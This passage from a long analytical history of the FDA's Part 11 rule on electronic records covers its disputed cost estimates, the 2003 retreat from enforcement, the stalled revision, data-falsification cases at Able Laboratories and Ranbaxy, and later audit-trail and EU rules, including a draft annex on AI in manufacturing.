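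The FDA's estimates did not cover the cost of keeping old records processable on new machines. In 1999 or 2000, one commenter said the agency had ignored the burden of keeping records in electronic form for the whole retention period. The FDA replied that it had already counted retention "in whatever form" under the predicate rules, but those rules did not require companies to keep old records processable.

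### The cost estimates

The best-documented figure comes from AMR Research. Martin reported that manufacturers expected to spend $100 million to $250 million each, and that some expected Part 11 to cost them more than the year-2000 problem. He did not say how many manufacturers AMR had asked or how large they were. He also wrote that most companies were still forming teams, interpreting the requirements and listing the systems they would have to fix, so they made their forecasts before they had the count of systems that a reliable forecast would need.

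CenterWatch (2002), which publishes news on clinical trials, put the industry-wide cost at an estimated $5 billion, more than double the cost of the year-2000 work. Its summary gives no method. The figure is hard to reconcile with AMR's, since $5 billion would pay for only 20 to 50 companies at AMR's rates. Both could be right if a few large drug makers accounted for nearly all the spending, but that would leave almost nothing for the thousands of smaller firms that the FDA expected to comply.

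Pharmaceutical Manufacturing's *21 CFR Part 11 Compliance Roadmap* (2013) cites unnamed analysts who put the cost of compliance at $5 million to $400 million per company, depending on its size and the state of its systems. MH&L News' *The FDA's Data Mandates* cites unnamed "recent studies" in which compliance cost as much as 25 percent of a manufacturing site's operating budget. None of these publications reported what a company had actually spent.

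Several groups benefited from high cost estimates. Trade associations needed large figures to argue for relief. Software suppliers and consultants sold the remedy and supplied much of the commentary in the trade press. NuGenesis, one of the companies whose product Martin recommended, ran a survey in 2001 in which 38 percent of respondents did not fully understand what the rule meant for their company. Three-quarters had begun work on compliance, but only 11 percent said they complied fully in at least some areas. Martin said that executives suspected suppliers and consultants of exaggerating the problem to increase their revenue, as they had suspected with the year 2000 computer problem.

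The FDA had the opposite interest, because it had certified in 1997 that the rule would have no net cost. It told PhRMA that the costs "are significantly offset by the substantial benefits" of trustworthy electronic records, according to the Pink Sheet's *Electronic Signature Rule Costs Offset By Efficiencies, FDA Tells PhRMA*. Its paperwork estimate was still 270,000 hours in 2000. By that estimate, a company subject to all four recordkeeping sections would spend 80 hours, or $8,000 at $100 an hour. The lowest AMR figure, $100 million, is 12,500 times as large.

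Much of that gap arises because the estimates measured different things. The FDA left out capital costs, while the manufacturers included the replacement of whole systems and may have included modernisation they wanted anyway. Martin encouraged such modernisation, advising companies to use Part 11 to streamline their operations. For large companies with many old systems, the evidence supports a cost far above the FDA's estimate, but not any particular total.

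Many smaller device makers kept their records on paper, according to the suppliers who spoke to MPO. Dan Matlis of Stelex, which worked with these companies on compliance, said that going electronic made no financial sense for several of his clients. The rule's direct cost to these firms was small, but the cost of its controls was now a reason to avoid the paperless records that the FDA had written Part 11 to make possible.

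### How often the FDA acted

Companies were responding to a threat that rarely led to formal action, at least by 2002. In *Enforcement Lulls as New Part 11 Rule Looms* (2006), the newsletter publisher FDAnews counted one warning letter that mentioned Part 11 by name in 2002 and none in the next two years. The FDA sent 755 warning letters of all kinds in 2002, according to the agency's *Warning Letters 1992 – 2002*.

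The count is incomplete because it starts in 2002, after the FDA's most active period, and leaves out letters that criticised electronic records without naming the rule. CenterWatch reported in June 2002 that the FDA was citing companies for Part 11 violations more often than before. Both accounts can be right, because inspectors also leave companies a list of observations at the end of a visit, and most of these never lead to a warning letter. MPO's sources said that inspectors were inconsistent and tended to raise Part 11 after finding other problems. A company could not tell from the published letters how an inspector would treat its own systems.

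The BioPharm article quoted five letters from 1999 and 2000 that describe serious failures. One company had lost test data from 23 chromatography instruments and had not investigated why. At another, unauthorised users could edit data. Microbiologists there had emailed reports that two lots of injectable penicillin had failed sterility tests because of mould, but the versions in the quality managers' official files differed significantly from the originals.

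The FDA could have pursued both the missing test data and the altered penicillin reports under the drug manufacturing rules alone. Investigators could expose the altered reports because the original emails had survived. Of these failures, the oxygen case is the one where the audit trail requirement was most clearly needed, because overwriting the values had left nothing to compare.

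## 2003: what the FDA stopped enforcing, and why

The FDA's retreat from Part 11 began with a review of its drug manufacturing rules, which it had last revised thoroughly almost 25 years earlier. On 21 August 2002 the agency announced *Pharmaceutical cGMPs for the 21st Century*, a two-year programme to modernise how it regulated drug quality (cGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice). In its *Pharmaceutical cGMP Initiative Questions and Answers* (2002), the FDA said it wanted to aim its limited resources at the manufacturing problems most likely to harm health. It also said it would keep enforcing the old regulations until new ones were ready. Six months later, however, it decided to stop enforcing much of Part 11.

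### From one withdrawn draft to a new policy

On 4 February 2003, six days before comments were due, the FDA withdrew its draft guidance on electronic copies, which was less than three months old. The agency said it wanted to limit the time companies spent on a document that might no longer represent its approach (*Part 11 draft guidance withdrawn*, The Gray Sheet, 2003). *FDA signals change in approach to Part 11* (2003), written by a consultant, described the draft's demand for copies that inspectors could process as nearly impossible to implement. The withdrawal still came as a shock, and some analysts speculated that the rule itself was finished, according to *FDA's New Initiative* (Harrold, 2003) in the magazine Control Engineering.

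On 20 February the FDA released a new draft on the scope of Part 11, a subject companies had wanted it to address since 2000. Five days later it formally announced the draft in *Draft Guidance for Industry on Part 11, Electronic Records, Electronic Signatures* (2003), and in the same notice withdrew the four remaining drafts and its 1999 enforcement policy. It had at first kept those four drafts because companies had already commented on them, but then decided that keeping them might cause confusion.

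The comment period ran until 28 April. The FDA had already briefed its field offices on the new approach by teleconference on 9 April, according to *21 CFR Part 11 Scope & Application* (Famulare, 2003), a presentation by the FDA official responsible for the guidance. Companies and other interested parties sent hundreds of comments, and the agency published the final version in early September. In its announcement, the FDA (2003) listed six changes, most of them clarifications. The changes included statements that Part 11 remained in effect and that the agency had no plans to reissue the withdrawn drafts.

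### A narrower class of records

The final policy had three elements:

1. The FDA would interpret Part 11 narrowly, so that fewer records came under it.
2. For the records that remained, it did not intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements for validation, audit trails, record retention and record copying. For legacy systems that met certain conditions, it did not intend to enforce any of Part 11.
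3. It would enforce all predicate rules, including their recordkeeping requirements.

The narrow interpretation depended on the rule's phrase "in lieu of paper records". Under the 2003 guidance, Part 11 covers records required by a predicate rule if the company keeps them electronically instead of on paper. If the company keeps both versions, Part 11 applies when staff rely on the electronic one to do regulated work. It also covers records that companies submit to the FDA electronically, and electronic signatures that replace the handwritten ones a predicate rule requires. It does not cover files that no predicate rule requires, even if a company used them to prepare a submission.

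The FDA recommended that companies decide in advance, and write down, whether staff would rely on the paper or the electronic version of each required record.

### Three records under two readings

The rule applies to required records that a company creates, modifies or maintains in electronic form. Before 2003, this could be read broadly, because someone who types a record and prints it has created it in electronic form. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *21 CFR Part 11* (May 2003) reports that some interpretations treated a chromatography system used to test drugs the same as a word processor used to write procedures. Companies had to prepare compliance plans for all of their electronic records, and the article blames this "one-size-fits-all approach" for most of the controversy.

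| Record | Broad reading | 2003 reading |
|---|---|---|
| A batch record that a computer prints, and that staff sign in ink and use on paper | Covered, because it began as an electronic record | Generally not covered, if the paper version meets the predicate rules |
| A database of batch data that staff print for the files but consult on screen to make decisions | Covered, with every control | Covered. The FDA enforces access limits and other remaining controls, and the company bases validation and audit trails on a risk assessment |
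| A word processor file of an operating procedure that staff print, sign and follow on paper | Covered, so the word processor needs validation | Not covered. If staff rely on the file instead, it is covered, but validating the word processor "would not be important" |

The printed batch record was the most contentious of the three. BioPharm International (2003) called the exemption the "typewriter clause", since an inspector would not examine the typewriter that produced a paper record. But unlike a typewriter, a computer can let someone change a stored laboratory result before printing it. If an analyst changed 94.1 percent to 98.3 percent, the printout would show only the passing result, with no crossing-out.

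The Society of Quality Assurance, a professional body for quality assurance staff in research, raised this problem in *Comments to FDA's Draft Guidance to Industry* (2003). It accepted that a word processor might not need Part 11 controls when people signed the printed document by hand, but it wanted audit trails on laboratory systems that process data heavily before printing. *The End of the 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion?* (2003), in the September issue of Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, called the exemption a loophole unless companies verified all the printed data. The FDA removed the draft's phrase about "merely incidental" use of computers, which the society had found confusing, but kept the exemption.

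Whether Part 11 applies to the database depends on how people use it, whatever the company's procedures require. The September article pointed out that staff with access to a computer system will use it, even if they are supposed to rely on paper. BioPharm International gave the example of a sales and distribution database, which would probably fall outside Part 11 until the company used it to trace products in a recall. This test is awkward to apply because the company would need the controls in place before the recall.

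The word processor was the simplest case, but the society asked whether files count as electronic records when a laboratory prints its procedures and keeps the files for the next revision. The final guidance does not address this directly, but its test suggests that they don't, as long as staff work from the paper.

### What replaced the four requirements

The FDA recommended that companies base decisions about validation and audit trails on predicate rules and on a "justified and documented risk assessment" of the effects on product quality, safety and record integrity. It added that audit trails could be particularly appropriate where users routinely create, change or delete regulated records, a description that fits most laboratory databases.

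Companies could supply copies of records in common formats such as PDF. If they could search or sort the originals, the copies should be searchable or sortable too, where this was reasonable and technically feasible. The FDA also did not intend to object if companies moved old records to microfilm, paper or a standard file format. They could delete the electronic versions as long as they preserved the records' content and meaning and satisfied the predicate rules. This removed the main reason to keep obsolete computers running, but it also meant that inspectors might no longer be able to reprocess old chromatography signals.

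A legacy system was exempt only if it had met all applicable predicate rules before Part 11 took effect and still met them, and the company had documented evidence that the system was fit for its intended use. The FDA's February draft had required compliance with the predicate rules but not documented evidence of fitness.

The society had asked whether a system modified for the year-2000 problem would still qualify as a legacy system. The final guidance said it would, as long as the changes did not prevent it from meeting the predicate rules. But according to the September article, few old systems had likely complied fully in 1997, because companies had often neglected basic requirements such as validation. BioPharm International noted that most software lasted five to seven years, so inspectors would look closely at any system a company still called a legacy system.

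The FDA continued to enforce the rest of the rule for both closed and open systems. This included limits on system access, checks on sequence, authority and devices, staff qualifications, accountability policies, control of system documentation, and all the requirements for electronic signatures and passwords.

In comments on the draft, a consultant at the engineering firm ABB Eutech, Per Olsson, criticized the FDA for not weighing the risk that each control addressed when it chose what to keep. Olsson (2003) gave the example of the requirement that software developers be competent, which the FDA kept for every system. Records of developers' competence matter much more for an untried system than for one that has worked well for years. He wanted the FDA to drop the selective exemptions and apply a risk-based approach to the whole rule.

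For many drug companies, the change was smaller than the list of suspended requirements suggests. The May article concluded that high-risk systems, such as those for chromatography, were essentially unaffected because predicate rules still governed their data. The September article expected considerable relief for some FDA-regulated industries, but much less for makers of drugs, biologics and medical devices, whose manufacturing, clinical and laboratory rules already contained many of the same requirements.

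### The legal effect

The FDA used guidance to set aside two positions from the preamble to the 1997 rule, without amending Part 11. In the preamble, it had refused to exempt legacy systems and had told companies to apply nearly all the section 11.10 controls to every covered record. In its September notice, the agency said that its new interpretation would apply wherever it differed from the preamble.

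The Society of Quality Assurance asked how a set of recommendations could seem to have more authority than a regulation. In practice, companies cared most about which violations the FDA would pursue, which the guidance addressed. But the guidance did not bind the agency, so companies had no legal right to rely on it.

The society also asked the FDA to define enforcement discretion. The draft said the agency would "not normally take regulatory action" on the suspended requirements, without explaining what an abnormal case might be. In the final version, the FDA said it did "not intend to take enforcement action" and listed this change as a clarification. BioPharm International was not satisfied. It wrote that companies could reasonably infer that the FDA would act only if there was a serious threat to public safety, but warned that this was an assumption.

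The final wording also changed how long the policy would last. The draft had tied both the narrow interpretation and the enforcement discretion to the period while the FDA re-examined Part 11. The final version tied only the enforcement discretion to that period. The society had asked how long the re-examination would take. The FDA gave no date but now said it expected to propose changes to the rule, which BioPharm International reported would take several years.

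### The FDA's three reasons

The FDA justified the change by citing concerns that some interpretations of Part 11 would:

1. restrict the use of electronic technology unnecessarily, contrary to the purpose of the rule
2. raise the cost of compliance significantly, to an extent that the agency had not contemplated when it drafted the rule
3. discourage innovation and technological advances without a significant benefit to public health

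It also wanted to spare companies the expense of meeting requirements that it might soon change.

The second reason was a concession, because the FDA had said in 1997 that the rule would have no net cost for industry. But the agency blamed interpretations of the rule, not the rule itself. The February draft had also suggested that people might have mistaken statements by FDA staff for official policy. The society asked the agency to remove that sentence because it seemed to criticise particular employees, and the final version omits it.

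Misinterpretation explains only part of the problem. Companies that spent money on audit trails, legacy systems and copies that inspectors could process had read the FDA correctly. The audit trail requirement was in the rule, the refusal to exempt legacy systems was in its preamble, and the demand for such copies was in an official draft. FDA officials also gave many informal opinions at conferences, which the September article called "podium policy", and some of these went beyond the rule's text.

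### What the commenters asked for in April 2003

The Industry Coalition on 21 CFR Part 11 was pleased with the draft. It asked the FDA to extend the risk-based approach to everything covered by Part 11, and to explain to field inspectors how enforcement discretion would work. It also pointed out that the FDA had not withdrawn its 1999 guidance on computer systems in clinical trials, which drew heavily on Part 11, and it wanted the new guidance to take precedence where the two conflicted.

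Other commenters wanted the FDA to finish defining the scope. Olsson asked whether a "required" record meant only one that a predicate rule names, or any record that a company needs to prove compliance. If a rule requires a written procedure, for example, the company might also need records showing that it had checked the procedure and trained people to follow it. The final guidance left companies to work this out from the predicate rules. Scantox, a Danish laboratory, said that expanding interpretations of "metadata" had significantly broadened the rule. Its *Comments on the draft Guidance for Industry* (2003) described an instrument that prints each result immediately without storing it, but does store the settings that control the analysis. Scantox asked whether those settings brought the instrument under Part 11.

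Olsson also questioned whether records were the right basis for deciding which computers needed strict control. A computer that runs a vial-filling machine may hold no Part 11 records, but an error in it could put the wrong amount of a drug in every vial. He thought ordinary validation should cover such systems, whether or not Part 11 applied to their records.

The Society of Quality Assurance supported much of the draft, including the new freedom over how to store old records, and agreed that people might have applied Part 11 too strictly. But it concluded that the FDA "has backed off too far and may increase record integrity problems". It called automated audit trails the most crucial means of protecting electronic records over the long term, and asked what the FDA would accept instead. It also pointed out that if poor controls had prompted Part 11, the systems built before the rule were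 the most likely to have them. For these legacy systems, it suggested allowing alternatives, such as written procedures, instead of a general exemption.

The September article supported this objection with the case of a company that had relied for almost 20 years on a program it had developed itself. When the FDA challenged the validation, the company confidently defended the program, then discovered a design flaw in how it rounded numbers, which cast doubt on many years of quality control results. Under the 2003 policy, such a program could qualify as a legacy system only if the company had evidence that it was fit for use. The predicate rules would also still apply, but someone would have to check that the program complied with them.

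Some people inside the FDA shared these concerns. In March 2003 Dennis Tajiri, a validation contractor, wrote to Paul Motise, the official who had chaired the 1992 working group, and later filed the exchange as a public comment. Motise replied that the agency was "backing away from part 11 safeguards, and meaningful regulation of the industry, in general" (Tajiri 2003, *Comment Record*). He encouraged Tajiri to send in his views and attend the FDA's April workshop. Tajiri worried that companies would treat the new approach as permission to validate less. According to the September article, some companies were already using risk assessments to avoid validating systems that the predicate rules clearly covered.

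### Why the FDA changed course

Industry pressure is the most obvious explanation. The five areas in which the FDA eased enforcement were the same five that it listed as the main subjects of complaints. BioPharm International reported that the dispute became acute when inspectors began citing companies for Part 11 violations and companies responded that they would go back to paper, which would have defeated the purpose of the rule. Industry also helped shape the alternative. ISPE, an international society of pharmaceutical engineers, convened a group of experts in cooperation with the FDA and released a paper on a risk-based approach to Part 11 at about the same time as the February draft. Harrold reports that the group wanted companies to concentrate on high-impact records, such as batch records and laboratory results, and considered ordinary validation and change control enough for records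 such as staff training files.

But pressure alone doesn't explain the timing. The drug makers' trade group had complained about Part 11 since 1999, and the FDA had responded with detailed drafts, the last of which was among the most demanding. The new factor in August 2002 was the agency's own programme. Pink Sheet's *FDA Part 11 Policy Should Take Risk-Based Approach, PhRMA Says* reports that the trade group cited the programme in asking the FDA to bring its Part 11 policy into line with it.

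The documents support the FDA's statement that the change grew out of this programme. The FDA's *Summary Progress Report* (2003) lists the Part 11 draft first among the milestones completed in the first six months. It also describes a plan to prioritise inspections of factories making sterile drugs, factories making prescription drugs, and newly registered factories that the FDA had never inspected. While ranking factories by risk, the FDA would have found it hard to defend a rule that treated a word processor like a laboratory system. However, the programme covered only drugs and biological products, while Part 11 also applied to food and medical devices, so the centres responsible for those products had to join the work on Part 11 separately.

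The FDA's denial that the programme was deregulation is harder to assess. Motise disagreed, and he knew the rule as well as anyone. But he had spent more than a decade on Part 11, and his short email contains no evidence about his colleagues' motives. Others thought the programme reflected continuing problems in factories. In Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA to Prescribe New Drug Manufacturing Standards*, Gordon Richman of the consultancy EduQuest suggested that senior officials must have been asking why well-financed companies still had basic manufacturing problems.

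The FDA's own limits also played a part, particularly its difficulty in giving consistent answers. The February notice named six officials to contact about the draft, each from a different part of the agency. From 1 March 2003 the FDA also required its specialist centres to review every warning letter about drug manufacturing before it went out, to catch inconsistencies. The cost of enforcement was probably not a factor, because the agency had sent few warning letters that mentioned Part 11 by name and ending them would have saved little.

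The September article argued that the FDA had also been wrong to assume in 1997 that companies already followed good software practice, when the usual standard was far lower. On this view, much of the cost that companies attributed to Part 11 was the cost of controls they should already have had. The article gave audit trails as an example, because a company that has to reject a batch needs to know for its own purposes what went wrong and when.

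This argument is persuasive for laboratory and production systems, but it does not justify applying the same controls to low-risk records. For those records, the rule's unclear scope is the better explanation, because it gave everyone a reason to do more than necessary. Tajiri told Motise that contractors were "maybe over interpreting the guidelines", and admitted that he had been conservative himself to avoid criticism for leaving out a test. Contractors and quality managers had little to gain from deciding that a record fell outside the rule. In autumn 2003 Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, told BioPharm International that the main task in rewriting Part 11 was to revise the preamble and clarify the rule's scope and intent.

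## After 2003: the stalled revision and the return of audit trails

The FDA intended its 2003 enforcement policy to last only until it had re-examined Part 11, but by the summer of 2026 it had not published a proposed revision and the policy remained in place. Drug makers nevertheless had to answer for their audit trails again, because falsified laboratory data kept turning up and the FDA could pursue it under the manufacturing rules.

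### A cancelled meeting

The FDA began by asking for advice on where the rule could be less prescriptive and how to avoid unnecessary controls and costs. Its April notice, *Electronic Record; Electronic Signatures; Public Meeting* (2004), invited manufacturers, software suppliers, consultants and consumer groups to a meeting in Washington on 11 June.

In line with those aims, they asked whether to write the narrow interpretation into the rule, whether to extend the risk-based approach to sequence and device checks, and whether the distinction between open and closed systems was still useful. They also asked questions that could have led to a stricter rule, including whether audit trail requirements should include safeguards to deter and prevent unauthorised changes as well as document them, whether Part 11 should cover the investigation of security breaches, and whether it should require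 configuration management for all of a system's hardware and software.

The FDA cancelled the June 2004 meeting, which fell on the day of former President Ronald Reagan's funeral. According to The Gray Sheet's *Part 11 meeting canceled* (2004), the agency did not plan to reschedule it and told speakers to send their presentations to the public docket instead.

### The petition to revoke the rule

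On 17 September 2004 the Industry Coalition on 21 CFR Part 11 (2004), by then made up of 13 trade associations, asked the FDA to revoke all of Part 11. It argued mainly that Congress had made the rule unnecessary. The Government Paperwork Elimination Act, passed in October 1998, required federal agencies to accept electronic records and signatures, when practicable, by October 2003. If a company followed the procedures that the White House budget office wrote under the Act, an agency could not reject its records merely because they were electronic.

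The FDA's original legal reason for issuing a regulation was that guidance could not override predicate rules calling for handwritten signatures. The coalition argued that the Act now overrode those rules, so Part 11 was no longer needed to permit electronic signatures. The only remaining question was whether companies still needed Part 11's controls.

The coalition said they did not. The budget office had told agencies to match security to the sensitivity of a transaction, stay compatible with technology in common commercial use, and consider setting conditions in policy documents instead of new regulations. The predicate rules would supply the rest. The coalition matched those for drug makers to Part 11 as follows.

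| Part 11 control | Predicate rule the coalition cited |
|---|---|
| Sequence checks | Written procedures for production, with a record of any deviation |
| Device checks | Checks on the accuracy of computer input and output |
| Limits on access and authority | Controls ensuring that only authorised staff change master records |
| Staff qualifications | Training of staff for their assigned tasks |
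| Control of system documentation | Controls over records of automated equipment |
| Audit trails | None named; the coalition pointed to the FDA's 2003 policy |

The match is close for staff qualifications, where the two rules have nearly the same requirements. For sequence checks, the coalition had to infer a good deal. It said that a rule requiring written procedures "clearly" obliges a company to build the order of steps into its software, but a company could instead train operators to follow the order. The coalition offered no specific rule for audit trails, the control that companies had complained about and that the Society of Quality Assurance considered the most crucial.

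Its use of the budget office's view of risk was also doubtful. The office had said that dealings between an agency and a company it regulates carry a relatively low risk of fraud or repudiation (one party later denying that it signed). But in 1997 the FDA was worried about an employee changing a test result inside the company long before any inspector sees it, and an established relationship between the company and the agency does little to prevent that.

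According to Medical Device Network, the coalition considered asking for a shorter rule, covering only the basic concepts of the 2003 guidance, instead of revocation. Its members decided against it because reopening a rule exposes every part of it to change, and Part 11 had already grown well beyond what industry wanted when it first approached the FDA. The stricter questions in the April notice suggest this fear was reasonable. Device makers had another reason to prefer revocation because most of them thought their own quality rules already covered recordkeeping.

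AdvaMed, the device makers' association, understood that the FDA was taking the petition seriously. But the agency did not revoke the rule.

### The revision that never appeared

For the next five years, consultants and trade newsletters expected a new rule within months. In June 2006, FDAnews reported that it would likely come at the end of the summer or in early autumn. By October, the expected date had moved to 2007. According to FDAnews' *Part 11 Revision Not Likely Until 2007* (2006), Rita Geiger, a consultant on the FDA's Part 11 advisory committee, said the team had finished its revision, but the agency's lawyers had returned it because it did not meet their requirements.

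Joseph Famulare, the official responsible for the 2003 guidance, told a conference that month, "Part 11 is coming." Two weeks later, he said in an interview that 2007 was more realistic because of the clearance process (FDAnews, *Famulare*, 2006). He told another meeting that "we're on a very slow-moving train with Part 11" (The Gold Sheet, *Part 11 guidance remains slow-tracked*).

Martin Browning, president of the consultancy EduQuest, did not expect the new version to be cheaper, because he believed companies would have to carry out a risk analysis before they could relax their validation. In Langel's *Mandatory Part 11 Risk Assessment Could Cost Industry Billions*, he said that most companies had no formal system for this and that assessing the risks could take far more information than documenting the records themselves. His estimate of billions of dollars has no published calculation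 behind it, and he sold advice on the subject, but his underlying point is sound. A company with 2,000 small systems might find it cheaper to apply one standard control to all of them than to write and defend 2,000 risk assessments.

The 2003 policy already relied on such assessments, but companies did not know what the FDA would accept. Some developed their own methods, while others waited for instructions. Ty Mew, president of the software company Ofni Systems, worried that without FDA direction, competing groups would each define their own standards.

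In 2009 the consultant John Avellanet wrote that the revision was complete and needed only final approval from the FDA's centres. His article, BioProcess International's *FDA 21 CFR Part 11 Revisited* (2009), gives the fullest description of it. Under the revision, companies would decide from a documented risk assessment whether a record needed an audit trail, and could keep the trail by hand. They would choose security measures by risk, with the help of industry standards, and the rule would no longer distinguish open systems from closed ones. Avellanet, who was selling a recorded seminar on the revised rule, expected the rule to be published later that year, but it did not appear.

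None of these accounts includes a public reason from the FDA for the stalled revision. The only specific obstacle reported is the lawyers' objection in 2006, and that report is second-hand. The 2003 policy probably contributed by removing the urgency of a revision. Companies already had most of the relief they wanted, and the FDA could still act against bad records under the predicate rules. A formal proposal would have taken effort from both sides and revived the argument over scope.

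### Inspections without a public report

Part 11 had meanwhile almost disappeared from warning letters. FDAnews found one letter naming it in 2005, sent to an eye and plastic surgery physician, and none in the first five months of 2006. The FDA still checked computer systems, though. In June 2010 a blogger's review, Computer Systems Validation's *21 CFR Part 11 Warning Letters*, found that letters to drug companies about security and electronic records instead cited section 211.68, the drug manufacturing rule on automated equipment. It was one of the predicate rules that the coalition had relied on in its petition.

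On 8 July 2010 the FDA announced a series of inspections to evaluate how well drug companies understood and followed Part 11, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA to Conduct Inspections to Evaluate Industry’s Electronic Signatures Compliance* (2010). Pharmaceutical Technology's *Regulatory Roundup* (2010) reports that the agency meant to enforce the requirements its 2003 policy had left in place, such as limits on access.

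The inspections began that December as an addition to routine visits. George Smith, who led the FDA's Part 11 working group, described them at a Chicago conference in June 2011. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *Rethinking Part 11* (2011), he said the work was not a survey, had no end date and would not lead to a public report. He listed several possible next steps, including more guidance, an amended rule and withdrawal of the 2003 policy, but would not say which was likely. Several consultants in the audience wanted the FDA to replace the 2003 guidance with something better.

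Smith also said that many manufacturers still wrongly assumed that Part 11 covered all their electronic records, so eight years of narrow interpretation had evidently not settled its scope. The inspections were also the best opportunity to find out whether companies had kept adequate controls once the FDA stopped insisting on them. The agency published no results, so outsiders had to judge from the cases that went badly wrong.

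### Two falsification cases

In May 2005 Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in Cranbury, New Jersey, stopped production and recalled its entire product line. It filed for bankruptcy that summer. FDA inspectors who examined the laboratory found that analysts had turned failing results into passing ones by changing sample weights, altering how the software processed the data, and substituting chromatograms from samples that had passed. Anyone who checked only the printed records saw batches that met their specifications.

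The laboratory's software kept audit trails, but the inspectors faulted the company's quality unit for releasing batches without reviewing the trails or the electronic data. Stricter enforcement of Part 11's audit trail requirement might not have stopped the fraud, because Part 11 requires companies to keep the trails but not to review them.

In the second case the false entries were dates. In May 2013 Ranbaxy USA, a subsidiary of the Indian generic drug maker Ranbaxy Laboratories, pleaded guilty in a federal court in Maryland to seven felony counts. The company agreed to pay $500 million, of which $150 million was for criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million was to settle civil claims. Among other things, it admitted making false statements to the FDA about stability tests on antibiotics from its factory in Dewas, India.

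A stability test shows how long a drug stays within its specification. The laboratory stores samples under controlled conditions and tests them at set intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. The company uses the results to support the expiry date on the label. Ranbaxy had tested some batches weeks or months later than it reported to the FDA. In some cases it had run tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, that should have been months apart. It had also kept samples awaiting testing in a refrigerator for unknown periods without telling the FDA. A drug that degrades in warm storage may look stable if it has been refrigerated.

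This did not require anyone to overwrite a result, so protecting old values, the audit trail feature that had cost companies the most, would not have helped. The useful part would have been the automatic time stamp. If an instrument records that it ran the three-month and nine-month tests on the same afternoon, a reviewer can compare that with the dates in the company's report. This works only if the original electronic records survive, someone looks at them, and the laboratory cannot reset the instrument's clock.

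The two cases show that paper copies were a poor basis for inspection, the weakness that commenters had identified in the "typewriter clause". Neither shows that relaxing Part 11 caused falsification, though critics of the 2003 policy might draw that conclusion. Ranbaxy's false reports dated from 2006 and 2007, after the change, but the predicate rules prohibited them throughout.

### Audit trails under the manufacturing rules

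The FDA published draft guidance on data integrity in April 2016 and the final version in December 2018. According to RAPS's *Data Integrity Q&A*, the agency attributed the guidance to a rise in violations that had led to warning letters, import alerts (which let officials stop products at the border) and consent decrees (which put a company under a court's supervision). Unger (2018) wrote in *FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance* that the FDA was late to give such advice. It had been enforcing data integrity since the early 2000s, but by 2018 most other major regulators had already published on the subject.

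The FDA brought audit trails back through its drug manufacturing rules, so it did not need to revive section 11.10(e), which it had stopped enforcing. The manufacturing rules require companies to keep complete data from every laboratory test, protect computer data from alteration, erasure and loss, and review production records before releasing a batch. None of these requirements mentions an audit trail, but a company whose database overwrites old results will struggle to show that its data are complete unless it has one. The FDA treats the trail as part of the record, so it expects companies to review the trail as often as the rules require them to review the data. Where the rules set no interval, a company can choose one based on risk.

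Lawyers objected to that step. FDA Law Blog's *New Data Integrity Guidance Imposes Significant Burdens* (2018) compared the two versions. In 2016 the FDA had recommended that companies review audit trails covering critical data with each record, before final approval. In 2018 it told them that where the regulations set a review frequency, they should "adhere to that frequency". This read like a requirement, although neither the statute nor the regulations had changed. The lawyers called it "regulation by guidance".

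They had a fair point about procedure. Guidance does not bind companies, but a company that ignored this one risked a warning letter citing a manufacturing rule that does. Yet the coalition had asked for much the same arrangement in 2004, when it wanted the FDA to revoke Part 11 and rely on predicate rules, with policy documents to explain them. Its members expected that approach to be more flexible, but it also made it easier for the FDA to ask for more, since the agency can revise guidance without a full rulemaking.

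The 2018 guidance is better targeted than the 1997 rule. Only the FDA's centres for drugs, biologics and veterinary medicine issued it, so it does not extend to every food company that keeps a required record. It also covers what happens after the computer has written the audit trail, which Part 11 left out and which mattered most at Able. But it gives companies less certainty, because they must work out from general words such as "complete" what their software has to record.

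### The rules in 2026

Part 11 still contains the audit trail requirement, and section 11.10 reads in the August 2026 eCFR as the FDA wrote it in 1997. Apart from the exclusions for food records, the only amendment to Part 11 concerns the letter in which a company certifies that its electronic signatures are binding. Companies had to send this letter on paper until the FDA's *Change of Address; Technical Amendment* (2023) allowed them to send it electronically.

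The update to Part 11 listed in the July 2026 rulemaking agenda may arrive late. Agencies often miss the dates in these agendas, sometimes by years (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). The same agenda includes a plan to amend the drug manufacturing rules for newer production methods, such as continuous manufacturing. The FDA now relies on those rules for its audit trail policy, so changes to them could matter to drug makers as much as a new Part 11.

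For device makers, the FDA has concentrated on validation. Its software assurance guidance, finalized in September 2025 and updated in February 2026, matches the amount of testing to the risk. It also encourages manufacturers to use system logs and audit trails, instead of screenshots and paper files, as evidence that they tested the software. Audit trails, which companies once resented as an extra cost, can therefore save them some paperwork. The FDA gives separate advice for clinical trials in *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations*.

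European regulators took a different route with Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines, their counterpart to Part 11. The 2011 version told companies to consider, based on a risk assessment, building an audit trail into each system, and to document the reason for any change to relevant data. In July 2025 the European Commission published a much longer draft for consultation. It would require systems where users can create, change or delete manufacturing data to have an audit trail that users cannot switch off or edit, and the software would have to ask for a reason whenever someone changed a value. Around 2000, American companies had feared that Part 11 required software to ask for reasons in this way, although the FDA had rejected that reading in 1997.

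The Commission published a draft Annex 22 on artificial intelligence at the same time. It covers machine-learning models in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a model that inspects filled vials for defects. In these applications, the draft would allow only models that no longer learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude generative AI and large language models from these uses, though companies could use them elsewhere if qualified staff checked the output.

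The draft would also require a company to define in writing what the model is for, set acceptance criteria before testing, and keep the test data separate from the training data. During testing, the system would have to record which input features contributed to each classification and, where applicable, how confident the model was. If the company tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to keep records of that person's reviews, which would let an inspector check whether the reviewer ever disagreed with the model.

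## Other recordkeeping rules that were cut back or rewritten

Like the FDA, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets and public companies, underestimated the cost of the records it required. It imposed three comparable duties between 1997 and 2012 and later cut back or rewrote all of them. Their histories partly resemble Part 11's, so they help to show which of Part 11's problems were specific to the FDA.

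### Internal-control audits under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, a public company's management must report each year on its internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a second person's approval of large payments. The company's outside auditor must then give its own opinion, known as an attestation, on those controls. Although section 404 is not a recordkeeping rule in name, it produced a great many records because a company cannot show that someone performed a check without keeping evidence.

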